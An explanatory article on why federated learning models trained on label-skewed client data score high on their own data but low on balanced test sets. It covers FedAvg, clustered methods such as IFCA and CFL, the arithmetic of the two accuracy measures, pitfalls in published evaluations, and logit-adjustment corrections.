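# Why federated learners trained on non-IID data can fail to generalise to balanced test distributions

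## Federated learning, skewed labels and grouped models

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data held by many parties without gathering the data in one place. Each party, or client, such as a phone, hospital or company, trains on its own data and shares information about the resulting model, usually its weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts). A client's data reflect its own circumstances, so some classes are common and others are rare or absent. A classifier trained on such data can score high on more data of the same kind but close to chance on a test set where every class is equally common.

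McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term "federated learning" with phones in mind. The photos people take and the text they type would be good training data for photo sorting and next-word prediction, but the text includes passwords and private messages, and there is a lot of data to upload. If the raw data stays on the device, a breach of the central server exposes less. Some risk remains because model updates also carry information. For example, an update to a simple word-counting model can show exactly which words the user typed.

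Organisations that hold medical or financial records have similar reasons to keep them in-house. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "cross-device" learning, with up to ten billion phones or other devices, from "cross-silo" learning, typically with 2 to 100 organisations. A phone will probably help train a given model only once, whereas a hospital can join every round.

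### One round of FedAvg

The standard method is federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the same paper. A server holds the current model and repeats four steps.

1. The server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current weights, w(t).
2. Each chosen client k trains its copy on its own nₖ examples, usually for several small steps of gradient descent. Each step changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of the model's error on the training examples.
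3. The client sends its new weights, wₖ(t+1), back to the server. The examples stay where they are.
4. The server averages the returned weights, and the result becomes the starting point of the next round:

w(t+1) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ(t+1)

The sum runs over the clients in that round, and n is the total number of examples they hold. If one hospital has 900 records and another has 100, the first hospital's weights count for 0.9 of the average and the second's for 0.1.

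Averaging two neural networks may not give a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their weights. The average was bad when the models had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. FedAvg relies on the second case, since every client in a round starts from the same weights w(t).

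### How client data differ

Most machine-learning theory assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that every example comes from the same distribution and that no example depends on another. In federated learning, "non-IID data" usually means that the distribution differs from client to client. Let Pᵢ(x, y) be the probability that an example drawn from client i has input x and label y. It splits into factors in two ways:

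Pᵢ(x, y) = Pᵢ(y) · Pᵢ(x | y) = Pᵢ(x) · Pᵢ(y | x)

The common types of non-IID data differ in which factor changes between clients.

Under label skew, the class frequencies Pᵢ(y) differ between clients, but each class looks the same everywhere. A client's class frequencies are its label prior, written π(y). For example, a hospital that treats mostly lung disease has many X-rays of pneumonia, and one that treats mostly sports injuries has many of fractures, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray at both.

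Feature shift is a change in the inputs that does not change the correct label for any given input. For example, people who write the same words use different slants and stroke widths. Avent and colleagues list separately the case where the same class looks different from place to place, such as parked cars that are covered in snow in only some parts of the United States.

Concept shift means that the same input has different correct labels for different clients. *Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019) describes an imagined app that learns which faces its users find attractive. If half the users like glasses and half do not, no single model can be right for everyone.

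Quantity skew means that clients hold different amounts of data, as when one person types all day and another rarely uses their phone. By itself it does little harm. Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026), in *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, point out that if the data are otherwise alike and the server weights clients by dataset size, the expected FedAvg update matches the update from pooled data.

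Real data usually mix these types. *Modular Federated Learning* (Vicente et al., 2025) gives the example of identical security cameras in gardens in different countries. The gardens look different, which is feature shift, and one camera will probably never record a cactus, so "cactus" is a missing class for that client.

Label skew and concept shift call for different remedies, because clients' labels conflict under concept shift but are consistent under label skew. With label skew, the clients hold different parts of the same task, and a model that recognises both pneumonia and fractures would be useful to both hospitals.

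### Simulating label skew

Researchers rarely have access to real client data, so they split a public dataset among simulated clients. According to Avent and colleagues, most experiments with artificial non-IID data use label skew, and how real clients differ remains an open question.

The older method gives each client a fixed number of classes. McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits by digit, cut them into 200 pieces of 300 images and gave two pieces to each of 100 clients, so most clients had images of only two digits. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) describes a general version, which assigns k random classes to each client and divides the examples of each class equally among the clients assigned to it. The method is still in use, and Tsai and colleagues tested it with one label per client and with two.

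The other recipe draws the class shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. In the form that *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives, client i's class shares are

pᵢ ~ Dir(α, α, …, α)

with one α for each class. A large α gives nearly equal shares. As α falls towards zero, almost all of a client's data come from one class. For ten classes and a client with 500 examples, the definition implies these averages:

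| α | Share of the client's largest class | Classes with no examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | about 1 of 10 |
| 0.1 | 67% | about 5 of 10 |
| 0.01 | 94% | 8 or 9 of 10 |

A balanced client would have 10% of its data in each class. At α = 0.5, the typical client has clearly more data in one class than in the others, but it has at least a few examples of nearly every class. At α = 0.1, one class makes up two thirds of the data and half the classes are missing. At α = 0.01, nearly all the data is in one class, usually with only a handful of examples from any other. *Rethinking LoRA* describes α = 0.5 as severe heterogeneity, which it is compared with IID data, but the two smaller values are a much harder test.

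Values of α from different papers are not always comparable. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) multiplies α by the overall class shares before drawing, so with ten equally common classes, its α = 1 corresponds to 0.1 in the table. *Benchmarking Data Heterogeneity Evaluation Approaches for Personalized Federated Learning* (2024) instead draws one list per class and divides that class among the clients. Clients then also get different amounts of data, and the averages in the table hold only roughly.

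Label skew makes even the ordinary shared model harder to train. With one set of training settings, McMahan and colleagues needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on MNIST when they shuffled the data, and 229 when most clients had examples of only two digits. Hsu and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with equal numbers of each class in the test set. With five of 100 clients taking part in each round, FedAvg's accuracy dropped to around 35% as the skew grew, compared with 86% for training on pooled data. Adding momentum at the server, so that each update also carries over part of the previous ones, kept accuracy above 75%. The clients' data were the same in both cases, so much of the loss came from how the server combined the updates.

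### Clustered federated learning

When clients differ a lot, one model for all of them may be the wrong goal. Clustered federated learning sorts clients into groups with similar data and trains a separate group model for each. *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* (Zhang, Williams and Toni, 2025) describes the aim as recovering the IID assumption within each group.

The procedure extends FedAvg. Clients train locally, the algorithm assigns them to groups, and the server averages weights within each group, using the formula above with the sum restricted to that group's members. Each client starts the next round from its group's model. Depending on the method, grouping happens once or in every round. *Comparative Evaluation of Clustered Federated Learning Methods* (Ben Ali, El-Rifai and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods by whether the server or the clients do the grouping.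 In some, the server compares the weights or updates that clients send, and in others, each client tries the available models and chooses one.

The best-known method of the second kind is the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA), which Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020) present in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*. The designer fixes the number of groups, k, in advance, and the server starts with k different models. In each round, the server sends all k models to the participating clients. Each client computes the loss of every model on its own data, picks the model with the lowest loss, trains it for a few steps and returns it with a label for the chosen group. The server then averages the returned models within each group. A client can switch groups in any round. The original version weights every client in a group equally. *Communication-Efficient Clustered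 Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026) builds on IFCA by weighting the average by sample count and initially grouping clients by the similarity of their data.

The starting models matter because a client can only choose among the models it receives. Ghosh and colleagues proved that training converges quickly if each model starts close enough to a different group's true solution. In their simulations with linear models, random starting points and a few restarts were enough.

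The IFCA experiments used images rotated by a different angle for each group. On MNIST with four rotations and 1,200 clients of 200 images each, IFCA reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for a single shared model and 80.1% for models trained by one client alone. Each test client used the group model with the lowest loss on its data, so in effect each group model was tested on images with its own group's rotation. The experiment had no deliberate label skew and every group had all ten digits, so it could not show what happens to a group model when classes are missing.

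Sattler and colleagues' algorithm, CFL, groups clients at the server. It first runs ordinary FedAvg on all clients until the shared model stops improving. At that point the average of the clients' updates is close to zero. If every client's own update is also close to zero, the model suits all of them and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, some clients still have large updates that cancel out because they point in opposite directions.

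In the second case, the server compares the directions of each pair of updates, u and v, using their cosine similarity, ⟨u, v⟩ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With two underlying distributions and plenty of data per client, the similarity is exactly 1 between updates from the same distribution and −1 between updates from different ones. With more distributions or noisier data, the similarities are less clear-cut, so the server splits the clients into two groups such that the highest similarity between updates from different groups is as low as possible. It then repeats the whole procedure within each group until no group needs splitting.

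Separate models are unavoidable under concept shift. In one test, 20 clients held CIFAR-10 images with the class names scrambled in four different ways, one for each group of clients. A single model reached only around 20% accuracy, but after three splits the clients were close to 60%.

Sattler and colleagues wanted clients that differ only in their label distributions to stay in one group. They gave one client the digits 0 to 4 and another the digits 5 to 9. Both clients' updates shrank towards zero during training, so by their criterion the two belonged together. They warned that splitting such clients typically lowers performance, because it restricts the transfer of knowledge between them. *A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* (2025) reports that some later methods nevertheless group clients mainly by the labels they hold, which keeps the skew inside each group.

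### Who needs balanced accuracy

IFCA and CFL both aim for a model that does well on each client's own data. Ghosh and colleagues minimise the expected loss on each group's distribution, and Sattler and colleagues want every client to have the model that best fits its local data. Own-distribution accuracy measures this, using test data with the same class shares as the training data. It may be all that matters for a phone keyboard that serves one person whose habits hardly change. High own-distribution accuracy can also be very easy to achieve. Avent and colleagues observe that if a client has only one label, a model that always outputs that label is enough.

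Balanced accuracy, measured on test data where every class is equally common, matters more to clients that join after training. A new client can join IFCA by picking the group model with the lowest loss, and CFL can place it by comparing its update with stored ones, but both procedures need labelled data from the client, which a newly opened hospital does not have. Avent and colleagues list clients with no data among the reasons to prefer a single general model. New clients that do have data may still differ from all those that took part in training, and *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) notes that performance commonly drops on such clients.

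Existing clients can also stop fitting their group. A lung hospital may open an emergency department and start to receive patients with fractures, a class that was missing when its group model was trained. Its past class shares are then a poor guide to the cases it will have to classify.

Other users care about rare classes even when their class distribution stays the same. If one scan in a hundred shows a dangerous tumour, a model that misses every tumour can still have 99% own-distribution accuracy, even though the radiologist may have wanted the model to find those tumours.

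## How a model can score high on its own data and low on balanced data

Own-distribution accuracy and balanced accuracy are both averages of a model's per-class accuracy. They differ only in how they weight the classes, so simple arithmetic is enough to work out how far apart they can be.

### Two averages of the same recalls

Suppose there are C classes. Class c makes up a share π(c) of a client's data, and the model labels a fraction r(c) of that class's examples correctly, which is its recall. Then

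own-distribution accuracy = Σ π(c) · r(c)

balanced accuracy = (1/C) · Σ r(c)

with both sums running over all C classes. Lin, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?*, give the second formula in terms of errors: the error rate on balanced data is the plain mean of the per-class error rates.

In this example, a client has ten classes, two common and eight rare:

| | Share of the client's data | Recall | Adds to own-distribution accuracy | Adds to balanced accuracy |
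|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 2 common classes | 45% | 0.95 | 42.75 points | 9.5 points |
| Each of 8 rare classes | 1.25% | 0.10 | 0.125 points | 1 point |
| All ten classes | 100% | | 86.5% | 27% |

The model scores 86.5% on data distributed like its own and 27% on balanced data. Suppose more training raises recall on the common classes to 0.98 but lowers it to zero on the rare ones. An engineer who looks only at own-distribution accuracy would keep the change because that figure rises to 88.2%, even though balanced accuracy falls to 19.6%.

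Subtracting one formula from the other gives the gap:

own-distribution accuracy − balanced accuracy = Σ (π(c) − 1/C) · r(c)

Unequal class shares produce a gap only if the model's recall also differs between classes. A model with a recall of 0.8 on every class scores 80% on any mix of classes. The gap is large when the model has high recall on the common classes and low recall on the rare ones, a pattern that training on skewed data tends to produce.

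The calculation assumes pure label skew, which makes r(c) the same on both test sets. Under feature shift, a client's model may also classify that client's pictures of a class more accurately than other clients' pictures, which widens the gap.

### The ceiling set by missing classes

If a model recognises only m of the C classes, its recall on the others is zero. Even with perfect recall on the m classes it knows,

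balanced accuracy ≤ m / C

A model that can predict only two of ten classes cannot exceed 20% accuracy on balanced data, and a model that can predict only one cannot exceed 10%, the same as random guessing. Accuracy on the client's own distribution has no such limit, because the client's test data contain no examples of its missing classes. If the client has m of the C classes in equal proportions, balanced accuracy is own-distribution accuracy times m/C.

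A model that always predicts the client's largest class has an average accuracy of 67% on the client's own distribution at α = 0.1 and 94% at α = 0.01, based on the Dirichlet averages in the previous section. Its balanced accuracy is 10% in both cases.

### Client models as the skew grows

Ye, Ayan and colleagues (2026), in *FedCC*, tested client models on both kinds of data. They divided CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, among ten clients and trained for 15 rounds, with 20 passes over the local data per round. These are the accuracies of the clients' models under FedAvg:

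| How the classes were divided | Local test data | Global test data |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 37.9% | 17.6% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.05 | 60.0% | 10.1% |
| Ten classes per client | 72.3% | 7.2% |

Accuracy on local data nearly doubles from the first row to the last, while accuracy on global data falls by more than half. Local accuracy rises because each client has fewer classes to tell apart and its most common classes make up more of its test set, not because the clients get better at recognising images in general.

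The last row closely matches the ceiling. A client with ten of 100 classes can reach at most 10% on balanced data, and 72.3% times 10/100 is 7.2%. So the client models recognised their own ten classes about as well on the global test as on the local one, and almost never recognised the other 90.

Ye and colleagues ran the same test on FedLC and FedMR, two methods that adjust local training for skewed labels, and on a method that also trains on unlabelled images. None did much better on global data. The highest score was 19.3% at α = 0.5, and with ten classes per client all three scored between 7.0% and 7.3%.

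The table also lists scores between 71% and 78% on global data for FedCC, the method that the paper proposes. These are not comparable with the other scores because FedCC lets a client's model answer "unknown", and the test counts that answer as correct whenever the true class is not one of the client's majority classes. The other models had to name one of the 100 classes. With ten classes per client, a model that answered "unknown" to every image would score 90%, well above FedCC's 77.9%.

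Lin and colleagues found the same pattern, and they describe their test sets explicitly. They divided CIFAR-10 among 20 clients and tested each client's final model on local data and on a class-balanced set of all ten classes. When they lowered α from 0.3 to 0.1, the local accuracy of FedLog, a method that gives each client its own feature extractor, rose from 76.8% to 88.9%, while its balanced accuracy fell from 29.3% to 19.5%. FedLog scored 0.00% at both settings on classes missing from a client's training data. At α = 0.1, it scored 15.1% on the two rarest classes that a client did have, so the missing classes were only part of the problem.

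Seven other methods that adapt models to individual clients also gained local accuracy and lost balanced accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The losses varied a lot. FedRoD, which keeps a general classifier alongside each client's own, lost less than two points on CIFAR-100 but more than 11 on CIFAR-10.

The choice of test data can reverse the ranking of two methods. At α = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, FedLog outscored FedAvg's shared model on local data, 88.9% to 44.8%, but scored only 19.5% on balanced data, where FedAvg's model scored 45.0%.

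### Before and after local training

A client's model changes during every round, so its scores depend on when the researcher tests it. In *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Hussaini, Theiß and Stein (2025) tested clients' models before and after local training. They point out that most work on personalised federated learning, which gives each client its own model, reports only the scores after local training.

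They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 in five environments:

- **IID:** every client has about the same number of examples and an equal share of each class.
- **Two classes:** every client has examples of two randomly chosen classes.
- **Label skew:** clients have equally many examples, but Dirichlet draws set their class shares.
- **Quantity skew:** each client has balanced classes, but Dirichlet draws set the amount of data.
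- **Label and quantity skew:** both vary.

Their main experiments ran for 100 rounds with 100 clients. Every client took part in every round and made five passes over its data each time. The authors repeated every run three times. For the global test, they combined the test sets of all clients. The combined set is roughly balanced because MNIST and CIFAR-10 have equal or nearly equal class sizes and the authors divided the whole dataset among the clients.

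FedAvg gave these accuracies, in per cent, on CIFAR-10:

| Environment | Own data, before | Combined data, before | Own data, after | Combined data, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 64.8 | 64.8 | 58.8 | 59.1 |
| Two classes | 31.1 | 31.1 | 88.0 | 17.5 |
| Label skew | 62.3 | 62.3 | 64.9 | 49.6 |
| Quantity skew | 67.2 | 67.1 | 60.8 | 60.6 |
| Label and quantity skew | 62.8 | 62.8 | 65.1 | 50.4 |

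Before local training, the two scores agree in every environment, even with two classes per client, because all clients have the same model and therefore the same recall for each class. One client may have two easy classes and another two hard ones, but averaging the scores over all clients also averages their class shares, which gives the accuracy on the combined data.

Local training creates the gap between a model's accuracy on its client's own data and its accuracy on the combined data. With two classes per client, local training raises accuracy on own data by 57 points and lowers accuracy on combined data by almost 14, to 17.5%. That is just below 20%, the maximum for a model that predicts only two of ten balanced classes. It is also again close to own accuracy times the client's share of the classes, m/C (88.0% × 0.2 = 17.6%). With Dirichlet label skew, the gap is about 15 points.

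Quantity skew produces almost no gap. Local training lowers scores by about six points there, but the drop is the same on both test sets, as it is in the IID environment. Adding quantity skew to label skew does not widen the gap either. These results suggest that label skew is the cause.

On MNIST with two digits per client, FedAvg's client models ended at 99.4% accuracy on their own data and 30.0% on the combined data. The second figure is above 20% because m counts all the classes the model recognises, which can include classes the client does not have. These models started from a shared model that scored about 86%, and five passes over two digits did not remove all of its accuracy on the other eight. Models that each client trained alone reached 99.1% on their own data and 19.6% on the combined data.

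The gap can also be small because the task is easy. Under Dirichlet label skew, FedAvg's client models scored 97.8% on their own data and 97.0% on the combined data for MNIST, but 64.9% and 49.6% for CIFAR-10. A method with no gap on MNIST may still have a large one on harder images.

#### The other methods in the comparison

Hussaini and colleagues compared FedAvg with three methods that personalise the models, as well as with training alone. In their own method, FLIU, a client does not replace its weights with the server's average but mixes the two:

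new weights = γ · (client's weights) + (1 − γ) · (server's average)

They tried fixed values of γ from 0.1 to 0.9 and a version that sets γ higher for clients with more data. APFL also mixes a shared model with a local one, and in FedFomo, each client combines models downloaded from a few other clients.

With two CIFAR-10 classes per client, FLIU with automatic γ scored 71.7% on own data and 31.9% on combined data before local training, while FedAvg scored 31.1% on both. With γ fixed at 0.5, FLIU scored 85.7% and 23.1%. After local training, FLIU no longer had an advantage on combined data. All its versions and the models trained alone scored between 16.9% and 17.4%, and FedAvg scored 17.5%. The mixing changed where local training started, but training on only two classes limited all the models to about the same accuracy on combined data.

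The results for APFL and FedFomo are harder to interpret. With 100 clients and Dirichlet label skew on CIFAR-10, both scored between 10% and 14% on each test, close to random guessing. With ten clients, APFL scored 72.8% and 64.6% on the two tests, slightly ahead of FedAvg's 71.9% and 61.4%. Both methods used training settings from the original papers without tuning, so the poor results may reflect unsuitable settings.

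Their summary score adds accuracy on the client's own data to accuracy on combined data, so a gain in the first can hide a loss in the second. For FedAvg with two classes per client, local training raises the sum from 62 to 105, even though accuracy on combined data falls by almost half.

#### The same effect in other experiments

*FedBABU* (2021) had already shown this effect by measuring accuracy separately on the classes a client had and the classes it lacked. With strong skew, local training sharply raised accuracy on the client's own classes and sharply lowered it on the missing ones. Averaging the clients' models reversed both changes, and the cycle repeated in the next round.

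Lin and colleagues measured how accuracy changes when clients adapt a finished shared model to their own data. One of their datasets, FedRS, has satellite and aerial images in 15 classes, divided among 135 clients. FedETF, which retrains the whole network at each client, raised accuracy on local data from 60.0% to 75.7%. But balanced accuracy fell from 60.6% to 35.4%, and accuracy on the classes a client lacked fell from 59.3% to 17.0%. FedRS clients also use different sensors and cover different regions, so some of the loss may come from feature shift.

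Another method, pFedGM, adapted only the classifier, the last part of the model, which turns the network's features into class scores. It gained 9.6 points on local data and lost 14.0 on balanced data. A client can therefore lose much of its balanced accuracy through changes to the classifier alone.

### Three traps in published results

#### Reporting only own-distribution accuracy

*Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (2026) reports an experiment that divides CIFAR-10's ten classes into K separate sets and gives each client classes from only one set. Each client's test set matches its training data. As K grew from 2 to 10, the accuracy of models that clients trained alone rose from 76.7% to 100%, while FedAvg's fell from 73.5% to 17.2%. On these tests, the models trained alone scored higher than FedAvg at every K.

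The formulas above roughly estimate balanced accuracy if a client's classes are equally common and a model trained alone has zero recall on the classes its client lacks. For FedAvg, the average accuracy over clients is close to balanced accuracy, as long as the clients' test data together cover the ten classes evenly.

| K | Classes per client | Trained alone, reported | Trained alone, implied balanced accuracy | FedAvg, reported |
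|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 76.7% | 38% | 73.5% |
| 3 | 3 or 4 | 78.4% | 26% | 55.4% |
| 5 | 2 | 85.6% | 17% | 32.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 10% | 17.2% |

On balanced data, FedAvg would be ahead in every row.

Adding a score from a balanced test set solves much of this problem, provided both scores come from the same model at the same point in training. *Decoupled Training with Local Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in Federated Learning* (2026) criticises earlier work for reporting accuracy on different sets of classes separately. It takes all its own scores from the final round. Two earlier methods in its comparison, pFedDC and pFedMMA, did better on clients' local classes but worse overall.

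Balanced accuracy is an average, so it can hide a failure on a few classes or clients. Lin and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on each client's missing classes and on its two rarest classes. In one test, they used a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest centre, which is the average of that class's features. They first computed the centres from all clients' images, then replaced them with centres from the client's own images for the classes it had. This raised accuracy on missing classes in CIFAR-100 from 55.7% to 61.9%, but accuracy on the two rarest classes fell from 57.8% to 1.2% because an average over very few images is unreliable.

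Their strictest score takes the lowest of each client's local, missing-class and rare-class accuracies, then averages these values over the worst quarter of clients. BTFL had the highest local accuracy of any method on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, at 89.5%, but its strictest score was 0.8%.

#### Treating a pooled test set as balanced

Many researchers build a "global" test set by combining the clients' test sets. *FedAvg for HAR* (2026), on recognising people's activities from sensor data, does this and calls a client model's accuracy on the combined set "generalization accuracy". This score shows how well the model handles other people's data, but it equals balanced accuracy only if the classes are equally common in the combined set.

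The model from the first example scores 86.5% on its own data and 27% on balanced data. It scores 57% on a combined test set if half the set comes from clients with the same class shares as its own data and the other half is balanced. This "global" score is more than twice its balanced accuracy, although its recall on each class has not changed. The more the test set resembles the model's own data, the closer the score gets to 86.5%.

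Balanced accuracy computed separately for each client can still hide poor performance on classes the client lacks. If a client's test set contains only two classes, the score averages only two recalls, and a model that can recognise only those classes can still score 95%. Readers therefore need to know whether the test set covers all the classes or only the client's own.

A model's score also depends on how the paper averages over clients. *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (2026) reports that one version of its method had a balanced accuracy of 72.3% when clients were weighted by the amount of data they had and 67.5% when they were weighted equally. The difference implies that clients with more data tended to have better models.

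#### Not saying which group model faces the global test

Clustered federated learning produces several models, so "accuracy on the global test set" can have several meanings. Suppose that ten classes fall into five groups of two, and that each group's model has a recall of 0.95 on its own two classes and zero on the rest. Each model then scores 19% on a balanced test set, so their average score is also 19%. If the experimenter instead sends each test image to the model for the group that contains its class, the score is 95%.

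Both numbers are correct, but they apply under different conditions. A client gets 19% if it keeps using its group's model and begins to see all ten classes. Getting 95% requires knowing which group each image belongs to before any model has classified it. Test clients get a similar advantage when they use their own labelled data to choose a group model, as in IFCA, if those data come mostly from one group's classes.

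Zuziak, Pellungrini and Rinzivillo (2025), in *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning Under Clustering-Agnostic Assumption*, score models on held-out client data and on a separate set with equal numbers of each class. They call the absolute difference between the two scores the "learning gap". In their experiments, groups of clients differ only in which classes they have and in what proportions. They use F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of a model's predictions for a class that are right), so their results are not directly comparable with accuracies. A small learning gap does not show that a model performs well, since a model that scores 0.1 on both sets has a gap of zero.

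*Enhancing Clustered Federated Learning* (2023) also uses two tests but names them differently. It measures "validation accuracy" on data that match the clients' training data and "test accuracy" on shared global test sets. Because "validation" usually refers to data for choosing a model's settings, readers could easily miss that the two scores measure different things.

Mean accuracy is also ambiguous when groups differ in size. *FedRC* (2023) reports mean local and global accuracy for three groups, and in one test the groups' data are in the ratio 8:1:1. If, in such a case, the large group's model scored 60% on a balanced set and the two small groups' models scored 20% each, the mean over the three models would be 33%, but the mean weighted by the amount of data in each group would be 52%.

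## How skewed labels bias the classifier, and corrections to the training loss

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes has two parts. The feature extractor turns an input x into a list of numbers, its features h. The classifier, which is the last layer, has a list of weights w(c) for each class c and multiplies it with the features to get that class's logit, z(c) = w(c) · h. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

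p(c | x) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(j))

with the sum running over all classes j. Skewed labels can harm both parts. Even if the features were perfect, though, training on skewed data would build the client's class shares into the classifier.

### Why the best classifier for a client favours its common classes

Clients usually train with the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p(y | x) for an example whose correct label is y. With plenty of data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones for the client's data. By Bayes' rule, these are

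p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · π(y)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The first factor measures how typical the input is of class y, and under pure label skew it is the same for every client. The second is the client's label prior. In terms of logits,

z(y) = log p(x | y) + log π(y) + a term that is the same for every class

So a class with half of the client's data has log 0.5 ≈ −0.7 built into its logit, and a class with 1% of the data has log 0.01 ≈ −4.6. An input has to look much more like the second class than the first before the model predicts the second class.

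*Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022), which introduced FedLC, uses the same derivation. It also defines label skew as a difference in class shares with the same p(y | x) at every client, which conflicts with the derivation where classes overlap. For example, a blurred X-ray that could show either pneumonia or a healthy lung is more likely to show pneumonia at a hospital where pneumonia is more common.

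A small example shows how large the effect can be. Each input is a single number. Inputs from class A follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution with variance one) centred at −1, and inputs from class B follow the same curve centred at +1. The logarithm of p(x | B) / p(x | A) is then 2x, so the best rule for a client is to choose B when

2x + log(π(B) / π(A)) > 0, that is, when x > ½ · log(π(A) / π(B))

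If the client has equal shares of classes A and B, the threshold is 0. If 95% of its data are in class A, the threshold moves to ½ · log 19 ≈ 1.47, beyond the centre of class B at +1. An input of +1 is 7.4 times as likely in class B as in class A, but class A is 19 times as common, so the model gives B a probability of 28% and classifies the input as A.

| Shares of A and B | Best threshold | Recall on A | Recall on B | Own-distribution accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
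|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 80 / 20 | 0.69 | 95% | 62% | 89% | 79% |
| 95 / 5 | 1.47 | 99% | 32% | 96% | 66% |
| 99 / 1 | 2.30 | almost 100% | 10% | 99% | 55% |

With a threshold of 0, the 95/5 client would have 84% accuracy on both its own distribution and balanced data. Moving the threshold to 1.47 raises accuracy by 12 points on the client's own distribution but lowers it by 18 points on balanced data.

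The threshold of 1.47 is the best possible one for new examples from the client's distribution, and no other rule would score above 96% on them. Collecting a million more examples with the same class shares would not move it. The bias is therefore not overfitting in the usual sense, where a model learns chance features of its training examples and does worse on new examples from the same source. The FedLC paper describes local models as overfitting to minority and missing classes, but its measurements show the models getting worse on those classes.

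The prior matters only where the classes overlap. If the centres were at −3 and +3, the 95/5 client's best threshold would be 0.49, and the model would score 99.9% on the client's own distribution and 99.7% on balanced data. This fits Hussaini and colleagues' finding that the gap was much smaller on MNIST's easy digits than on CIFAR-10.

### What training does to rare and missing classes

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows how the bias gets into the weights. For one example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of class c is

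- p(c | x) − 1 if c is the correct class
- p(c | x) if it is not

Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative. Every example therefore raises the logit of its own class and lowers all the others, each in proportion to the probability the model currently gives it. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *MAP*, write the resulting change in a class's weights as a pull and a push:

w(c) ← w(c) + η · Σ (1 − p(c | x)) · h − η · Σ p(c | x) · h

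Here η is the learning rate. The first sum runs over the client's examples of class c and pulls w(c) towards their features, while the second runs over the client's other examples and pushes w(c) away from theirs.

For a rare class, the pull comes from a few examples and the push from many. The FedLC paper works out when the push wins. Suppose a client has n(A) examples of a common class and n(B) of a rare one, with average features h(A) and h(B) that point in broadly similar directions. One training step tends to lower the rare class's score on its own examples when n(A) / n(B) is well above

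D = [(1 − p₁) · ‖h(B)‖²] / [p₂ · h(A) · h(B)]

where p₁ is the probability that the model gives B on examples of B, and p₂ is the probability that it gives B on examples of A.

Suppose a client has 1,000 examples of A and 20 of B, a ratio of 50. Both feature vectors have length 1, and their dot product is 0.5. If the shared model starts with p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.1, D is 10, which is below 50, so B's score falls on its own examples. Once p₁ has dropped to 0.1 and p₂ to 0.01, D is 180, so the pull is stronger and the score rises a little. The score settles between these two points, where it is low but still depends on the input.

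A missing class has no such balance. With no examples of the class, the first sum is empty, and all that remains is

w(c) ← w(c) − η · Σ p(c | x) · h

Training only ever pushes its logit down on the client's examples. The push fades as p(c | x) approaches zero but never reverses.

Li and colleagues observed this in a network trained on eight of CIFAR-10's ten classes for 50 passes over the data. The gradients for the two missing classes were large at first and close to zero by the end, so most of the damage to their weight vectors happened early. After one pass, the two vectors were almost identical, because neither had been pulled towards its own class and the same images had pushed on both. Even with good features, such a classifier could hardly have told the two classes apart.

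The FedLC paper measured the effect on accuracy by training a shared CIFAR-10 model with five clients for 400 rounds, then testing every class before and after one more local update. All clients started that update from the same model, so any differences afterwards came from their data. After the update, a client's accuracy was higher than the shared model's on its majority classes, far lower on its minority classes, and almost zero on classes missing from its data. The class shares alone predict this pattern, but the test could not separate changes in the classifier from changes in the features.

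### Taking the prior back out

If the classifier's bias is log π(y), subtracting log π(y) should remove it. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, develop this old idea for neural networks. They aim for the lowest error rate on balanced data. The prediction that achieves it is the class under which the input is most likely, meaning the one with the highest p(x | y), and class shares do not enter into it. Since the trained logit equals log p(x | y) + log π(y) plus a shared term, the corrected prediction is

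the class with the largest z(y) − τ · log π(y)

with τ = 1 if the model's probabilities are accurate. The client needs only its own label counts and does not have to retrain anything.

In the Gaussian example with a 95/5 prior, the logit of B minus the logit of A is 2x − 2.94. The correction adds 0.05 to class A's logit and 3.00 to class B's, which leaves a difference of 2x. The decision threshold returns to 0 and balanced accuracy rises from 66% to 84%. Accuracy on the client's own distribution falls from 96% to 84%, because recall on the common class drops from 99% to 84%. The correction is therefore a poor choice for a client that will only see its own mix of classes.

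The correction can also go into the training loss, with the opposite sign:

loss = −log [ π(y) · exp(z(y)) / Σ π(j) · exp(z(j)) ]

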